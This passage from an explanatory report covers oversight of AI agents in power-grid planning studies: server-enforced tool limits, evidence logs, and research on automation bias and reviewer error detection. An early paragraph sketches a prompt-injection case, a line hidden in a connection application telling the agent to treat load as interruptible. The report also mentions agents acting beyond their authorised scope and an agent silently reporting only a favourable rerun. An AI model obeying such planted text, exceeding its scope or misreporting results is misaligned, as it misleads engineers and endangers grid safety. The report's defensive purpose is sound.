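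The simulator's tool server enforces the limits on each function. It lets the agent remove line 1 or line 2, because the engineer put both on the outage list, but it rejects a request to remove line 3. It locks the total demand at 180 MW, so the agent can't remove the overload by cutting off the new customer. If the customer had signed a contract to reduce its demand after a failure, the engineer could unlock that amount and record the contract as the reason.

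Writing "do not change the demand" in the agent's instructions would be much weaker than having the server block the change. The agent might misunderstand the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. An outsider might also override it through prompt injection, which CISA lists among the risks, by putting instructions in text that the AI reads. For example, a connection application comes from outside the utility, and an applicant could hide a line in it instructing the agent to treat the load as interruptible. The server would still block the change, because it never reads the application.

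In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Utilities therefore have good reason to enforce limits through accounts, networks and tool servers that the agent cannot change.

The folder should be on a computer with no network route to the control centre and no control-centre passwords. Current grid data can arrive through a one-way export. If the agent can run shell commands, the utility has to apply the same limits to the whole computer. Someone should test these barriers by trying to reach a control-centre address from the agent's account, since a firewall rule can be wrong.

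Finally, the agent can submit its report but not release it. A named engineer releases it from a separate account that the agent can't use. The approval should apply to one exact version of the report and its log, identified by their hashes. If anyone later changes a figure in the report from 106% to 96%, the report's hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

Read-only access and the missing network route limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't make the study correct. If the owner's records still list the old rating, the engineer will approve a wrong study even though the system is secure.

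The arrangement also takes time, and an engineer who has to approve 50 harmless changes a day may start approving them without looking. The program should therefore accept expected changes automatically and require approval only for the rest. In this study, that might mean one approval request or none.

### What the log must hold

An evidence log should let an engineer who had no part in the study repeat it and get the same loadings. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, but a grid study needs more than that:

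| Record | Entry in the two-line study | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Study case version | File name, hash and date of the copy | Start from the same grid |
| Source data | 170 MVA emergency rating, the owner's record and its date | Judge whether the rating is current |
| Standard version | TPL-001-5.1, US, loss of a single circuit at 138 kV | Apply the same rule |
| Interpretation | Cutting off the new customer not allowed; name of the engineer who decided | See how the text was read |
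| Model version | Exact version, settings, instructions and surrounding software | Investigate the agent's choices |
| Simulator version | Release number, solver method and tolerance | Solve the case in the same way |
| Tool inputs | Every command in order, including failed ones | Repeat the same steps |
| Raw outputs | Convergence messages and all flows, including zero on the failed line | Check the summary against the results |
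| Edits | Every change to the case or report, by whom, with old and new values | Separate the agent's work from people's |
| Approver | Name, time, comments and hashes of the approved files | Establish who accepted what |

The software that runs the tools should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to alter it.

To repeat the study, the second engineer should rerun the recorded commands. Asking the agent the same question again is a separate test of whether its choices are stable.

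The log has to include failed and abandoned runs. Suppose the agent first got a result of 106%, then changed a setting, got 96%, and reported only the second result. A reviewer would see no problem in a log of the final run alone, but could find the changed setting in the full log.

Storing full results costs too little to justify keeping only summaries. A study that records the flow on 10,000 lines for each of 10,000 outages produces 100 million numbers, which at eight bytes each take up 800 megabytes before compression. A utility can store that for as long as anyone relies on the study, and should probably keep it for some years after the equipment goes into service.

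Such a detailed log is sensitive. CISA warns that engineering data such as network diagrams and equipment inventories stay valuable to attackers for a long time. The log of a contingency study reveals even more, because it lists the failures that would do the most damage. The utility should restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the study case, and check whether the language model's supplier keeps a copy of what the agent sent.

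## How well people catch errors in automated advice

An engineer's sign-off stops a wrong study only if the engineer notices the error. The rules on responsible charge set how involved the engineer must be in the work, but they don't show how many errors a reviewer will find.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with too little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes it as relying too heavily on a system's output while discounting information that contradicts it. A person may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or may follow a wrong recommendation. In the two-line example, an engineer makes the first mistake by reading "no violations" and never looking for an overload, and the second by accepting the agent's plan to disconnect the firm customer. A bad recommendation at least gives the reviewer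 something to question, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had only an empty alarm log, which they trusted over two phone calls from a neighbouring utility.

An experiment on how well people catch errors in automated advice has to include wrong advice and count how often people reject it. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because if 5% of an agent's drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. The experiment also has to count how often people reject good advice, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

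### Experiments with grid operators

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test how operators use AI advice on contingencies. The published pilot, run in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had one participant. He had to resolve seven problems on the standard 118-bus network, such as low voltages after the loss of a 345 kV line. He worked on each with and without ACAT, a neural-network tool that recommends corrective actions. He could try a plan on one console before carrying it out on another, which stood in for the real grid.

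The table gives his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. The times are apparently in seconds. The last two columns add up how far equipment on the "real" console was still outside its limits when he finished, so zero is best.

| Equipment lost (difficulty) | Time without | Time with | Excess left without | Excess left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 kV line, light load (easy) | 591 | 0 | 112.69 | 8.41 |
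| 345 kV line, light load (easy) | 462 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| 345 kV line, overloads (easy) | 417 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer, overload (medium) | 468 | 918 | 0 | 0 |
| 345 kV line, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer, voltage collapse (medium) | 289 | 148 | 45.63 | 78.99 |
| 345 kV line, risk of blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 0.88 | 0 |

The first row shows zero because the participant reused a solution he remembered from an earlier run, so it isn't evidence that the tool helped. Without that row, he averaged 467 seconds alone and 544 with ACAT. The difference may mean little, because the researchers found no statistically significant effect on time and he was getting faster as the sessions went on. On the medium-difficulty overload, he took almost twice as long with ACAT, even though he had already solved it once. He spent part of the extra time checking the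 recommendation.

He showed little sign of automation bias. ACAT often recommended cutting off demand, which operators treat as a last resort, and he avoided doing so in every scenario. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated his trust in the tool at about 2 out of 5, a point lower than his trust in the written procedures. ACAT also identified equipment by bus number instead of the substation names that operators use. An experienced operator can easily reject advice that breaks with normal practice, but an old rating of 190 MVA doesn't look strange, so his scepticism here is weak evidence that he would have caught it.

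The participant made his clearest mistake after he had checked a plan. In the voltage-collapse scenario, his plan cleared every violation on the study console. He then left out one step on the "real" console, confident that the grid didn't need it, and finished with more violations than he had without ACAT. A planning engineer could make the same mistake by making small changes to a study after the last simulation, which is a good reason for approval to cover only one exact version of the study.

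On a questionnaire, the pilot participant reported almost no difference in workload with and without ACAT. His heart-rate measurements suggested more mental effort with ACAT in three of the six scenarios that had enough data and less in one. The measurements were less consistent in the other two. The researchers didn't measure a detection rate. ACAT was at an early stage of development, and the pilot is more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about operators.

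*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions, which gives operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, recommendations for preventing overloads during the next 24 hours. The tool worked too well for the study to test the operators' vigilance. All eight senior operators who use it worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often, for an average score of 90 out of 100. Three of them then used the tool freely and rated their workload at zero.

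Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test included no case in which the AI gave a poor suggestion. It therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would catch its mistakes. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last screen, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew what to do. Skipping it saves time on a normal day, but a wrong switch would be easiest to see on that screen.

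*Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016) describes a study at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, of how automation affects people who run local distribution grids. The researchers call it the first empirical study of the subject. Operators from Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility, restored supply after simulated outages, with and without software that locates a fault, isolates it and reroutes power. The software was conventional automation, not a language model. The researchers expected it to speed up restoration, but also expected that in complicated outages, operators who depended on it would lose track of the grid's condition and make more errors.

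*To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016), a slide presentation on the same project, reports that the most expert operator was the slowest, but leaves open whether this was due to experience or a lack of practice with the software. Operators seemed less aware of the grid's condition than they should have been. They tried to finish quickly, made decisions on screen before contacting the field crew, and sometimes opened or closed switches to see what would happen. The slides give no error rates. Operators may have behaved this way partly because careless switching in a simulator can't hurt anyone.

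A control-room test only partly resembles a desk review. Under the procedures in the Pacific Northwest pilot, operators had 15 minutes to correct the worst voltage problems, whereas a planning engineer may have days and can phone the equipment owner. The extra time should help, but planners get slower feedback. An operator in a simulator finds out within minutes whether a decision was right, while a planner who signs a false-safe study may not find out for years and so has far fewer chances to learn when to trust an agent.

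Kemabonta and colleagues list ten known errors made by agents on grid studies, six of which they caught through their own oversight. This is still the closest we have to a detection rate for such agents.

### Evidence from other work

Power engineers have to rely on evidence from other fields, as does the US nuclear regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from research in fields such as aviation and defence, with only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting.

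The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks which found that people using conventional automation overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. It also cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Pilots and doctors resemble engineers in their training and accountability, but pilots often have only seconds to respond. The tendency to overlook what a system hasn't flagged probably carries over to engineers better than any particular error rate, because a reviewer with more time still doesn't know where to look.

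In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. Labelling data is much simpler than reviewing a grid study, and mistakes in the experiment put no one's electricity supply at risk, but the effect of effort seems likely to carry over. An engineer can approve a report with one click, while questioning a rating means writing to the owner, waiting for an answer and explaining the delay to the applicant. A utility could reduce that difference by having software draft the query and by not counting the delay against the reviewer.

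*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for trusting expert reviewers. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did a task that matched their real work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

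An engineer reviewing a grid study is closer to the second group. But the four negative results don't show that experts are immune to automation bias, because small studies can miss a moderate effect. According to the survey, many of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, and the difficulty of making predictions can increase the bias. A planning study is a prediction about a future grid, but the engineer can check much of it by calculation, unlike a prediction about a person.

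Checking AI advice can also add to operators' workload. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a control-room experiment, participants tended to see the AI as an additional workload. Those who considered the AI more important also trusted it more, found it more of a burden and reacted faster. These are correlations, so the AI may not have caused the faster reactions. But they suggest that a tool can speed up people's reactions without making their work feel easier, which is a reason for utilities to measure reaction time and workload separately.

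### RAND's simulation of many operators with AI

Even perfect review of each decision might not protect a grid on which many companies use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues explored this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). They adapted an existing game-theory model with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much to consume on behalf of their customers. Each player has its own costs or revenue, and all pay a large penalty when supply and demand don't match.

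At each step, the program picks one player at random to choose a new action, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that player off. The player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the player's payoff if everyone else stays put, $A$ is the set of available actions, and a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. Players with AI could choose from every possible action. Players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. In this version of the model, then, "AI" means nothing more than a longer list of options.

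Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each kind and ran each set-up 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs less the penalty, which has a maximum near zero. With few AI players, welfare rose steadily towards that maximum. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then dropped sharply, to around −4.5 million. The paper treats the set-up with six AI players of each kind as stable in one passage and unstable in another.

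The drop comes from occasional bad choices, because the formula gives even poor actions a small probability. A player limited to nearby actions can make only small mistakes, which the next players can offset, but a player with every option can swing from very low to very high output in one step, and the others may be unable to compensate. When the researchers limited the AI players to nearby actions as well, the runs no longer collapsed, but performance settled at about −970,000, well below the roughly −15,000 reached when only a few players had AI.

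When the researchers separately tested three other advantages (acting more often, losing communication less often and choosing the best action more reliably), none caused a comparable drop. The working paper has not had formal peer review, and its base model only partly reproduced the original results. The effect also depends on AI players sometimes choosing a bad action at random from an unrestricted list, which a sensible developer would try to prevent.

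Nobody in the simulation reviews a recommendation, so its results are not evidence of how well people catch errors. A popular article from RAND describes operators without AI as struggling to make sense of the other operators' unexpected moves, but in the paper those players have fewer options and don't interpret anything. The paper recommends human oversight or restricting AI to less critical roles, but the simulation runs tested only limits on the range of actions.

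The simulation points to a coordination problem that ordinary review could miss. Suppose a line has 100 MW of spare capacity, and two neighbouring utilities each approve a plan that would send another 80 MW over it after a failure. Each utility's study is correct on its own, so a careful engineer could sign either one. But if the same failure triggers both plans, the line is overloaded by 60 MW. The utilities would have to share their pending plans to find the conflict, and would have to do so more often if agents produce plans faster.

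### Designs for review

Reviewers can check a report in several ways, and the two-line example shows how much the choice matters. The correct loading was 106%, but the wrong reports gave 53% (no line removed), 95% (old rating) and 94% (firm customer cut off).

| Way of reviewing | Errors it could expose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | 53%, if the reader does the sum | Studies in other fields find that people miss errors |
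| Rerun selected cases | 53% | Proposed for control rooms; one operator did something similar in the Pacific Northwest pilot |
| Calculate independently from separate data | 53%, 95% and 94% | Proposal; developers have tested second programs on the same data |
| See the evidence before the recommendation | 94%, and 95% if the rating's date is visible | In use at TenneT, but without wrong advice |
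| Review drafts with seeded errors | None directly; it measures the reviewer | Experiments in other fields use wrong advice; a proposal for grid studies |

Reading the agent's explanation is the weakest way to catch its errors because the agent wrote the explanation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment with 180 online participants in which the software's explanations always supported its suggestion, right or wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation had to cite contradictory or ambiguous figures, which gave an attentive reader a clue. By contrast, an agent explaining the 95% loading would cite a flow of 180 MW and a rating of 190 MVA, and the reader would find no contradiction.

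A reviewer who reruns cases can do better. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) proposes a workflow in which an operator receives a ranked list of actions, tests them in a power-flow simulation and confirms the best one. In a large planning study, the reviewer has to choose which cases to rerun. If a fraction $q$ of the results is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in $m$ randomly chosen cases is about

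$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If 50 of 10,000 outage results are wrong, rerunning 100 at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one error, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 600 reruns. A computer can rerun all 10,000 overnight, so there is little reason to check only a sample. The engineer's time is better spent setting up a few cases from scratch, because repeating the agent's commands also repeats any wrong inputs.

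In an independent calculation, a second engineer would get the ratings from the owner's current records, apply the outage and read the load-loss table before seeing the agent's interpretation. This could expose all three errors in the example, but not a rating that is also out of date in the owner's records. Because this is the most expensive method, a utility might reserve it for studies whose result is within, say, 15% of a limit and for a random sample of the others. The sample is essential because the 15% rule would not catch the 53% report.

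At TenneT, operators see the forecast overloads before they open the list of proposed remedies, and the tool gives evidence for and against each option. Viebahn and colleagues say this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they didn't compare it with a version that gives a single recommendation. A grid study could follow the same order. The engineer would first see the flow, the rating with its date, and the demand served before and after the outage, then record a conclusion before opening the agent's. An engineer who had written "106%, needs reinforcement" would then have to explain any change to that conclusion. Someone in a hurry could still click through the evidence without reading it.

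Seeded errors are mistakes that a utility deliberately puts into some drafts to test whether reviewers find them. If only 1% of real drafts are wrong and an engineer reviews eight a week, the engineer will see a wrong one about every three months, which is too rarely to measure a detection rate. One seeded draft a week would give 20 results in five months. A reviewer who caught 14 of the 20 would have a measured detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Pooling results from several reviewers would narrow that range. The seeded drafts should contain old ratings, failed outage commands and misread footnotes, because a reviewer who is good at spotting typing errors may still miss those. The utility also needs a reliable way to stop seeded drafts from being sent out.

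In the experiments reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public classified pictures of aircraft before and after they received advice, some of it inaccurate. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI or a human analyst. Comparing the two answers shows how often bad advice turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. A utility could make the same comparison by asking reviewers to estimate the worst loading before they open a draft seeded with errors.

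The AI4REALNET project, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, may lead to better tests for operators. Its evaluation plan has 12 scenarios, 62 performance measures, and programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Adding plausible but wrong recommendations to those scenarios would fill the gap in the TenneT test.

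### Experienced reviewers, more drafts and less practice

Engineers have good reason to say they can catch errors in automated advice. They have reviewed the output of complex simulators for decades without checking every equation. They know roughly what a plausible loading looks like, they can ask colleagues, and they are accountable for what they sign. The Pacific Northwest participant rejected advice that no operator would normally follow, and the survey found less bias among experts doing their own kind of work.

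That experience, though, came from reviewing the output of a simulator, which returns the same answer whenever it is given the same case and settings. Engineers have had years to learn where it fails. An agent given the same case can choose different steps on different days, and it writes the conclusion too. Engineers also gained that experience with a lighter workload. An engineer who has five hours for each of eight studies a week would have only half an hour for each of 80. Nobody in the experiments above had to review drafts at that rate, so the results may well overstate how reliably reviewers catch errors.

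People may also check less after a run of good drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, and it suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well the system performs. A utility could therefore place most of its seeded errors in a reviewer's first few weeks with an agent, before skimming becomes a habit.

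Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that repetitive tasks can become so boring that people make more errors, and they consider these tasks good candidates for at least partial automation. But someone then has to monitor the automation, which may be just as boring. Loss of practice takes longer to appear. Cassiadoro and colleagues also point out that control-room staff must stay competent at some high-impact tasks they may never perform in their careers. If agents prepare nearly all studies, building a study case by hand could become that kind of task for planners.

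New engineers risk never acquiring the skill, rather than losing it. Someone who has spent two weeks assembling a study case has probably seen contradictory ratings and learned which owners are slow to update their records. An engineer who has only ever reviewed finished drafts might accept 190 MVA without questioning it. This concern is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The Pacific Northwest participant worked over three partial days, and none of the grid experiments followed people long enough to show a decline in skill.

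A utility could limit the loss by having every planner prepare one case a year without the agent. At two weeks each, that would take about 4% of a planner's working time. The utility could also use these new cases to compare the agent's work with its engineers'.
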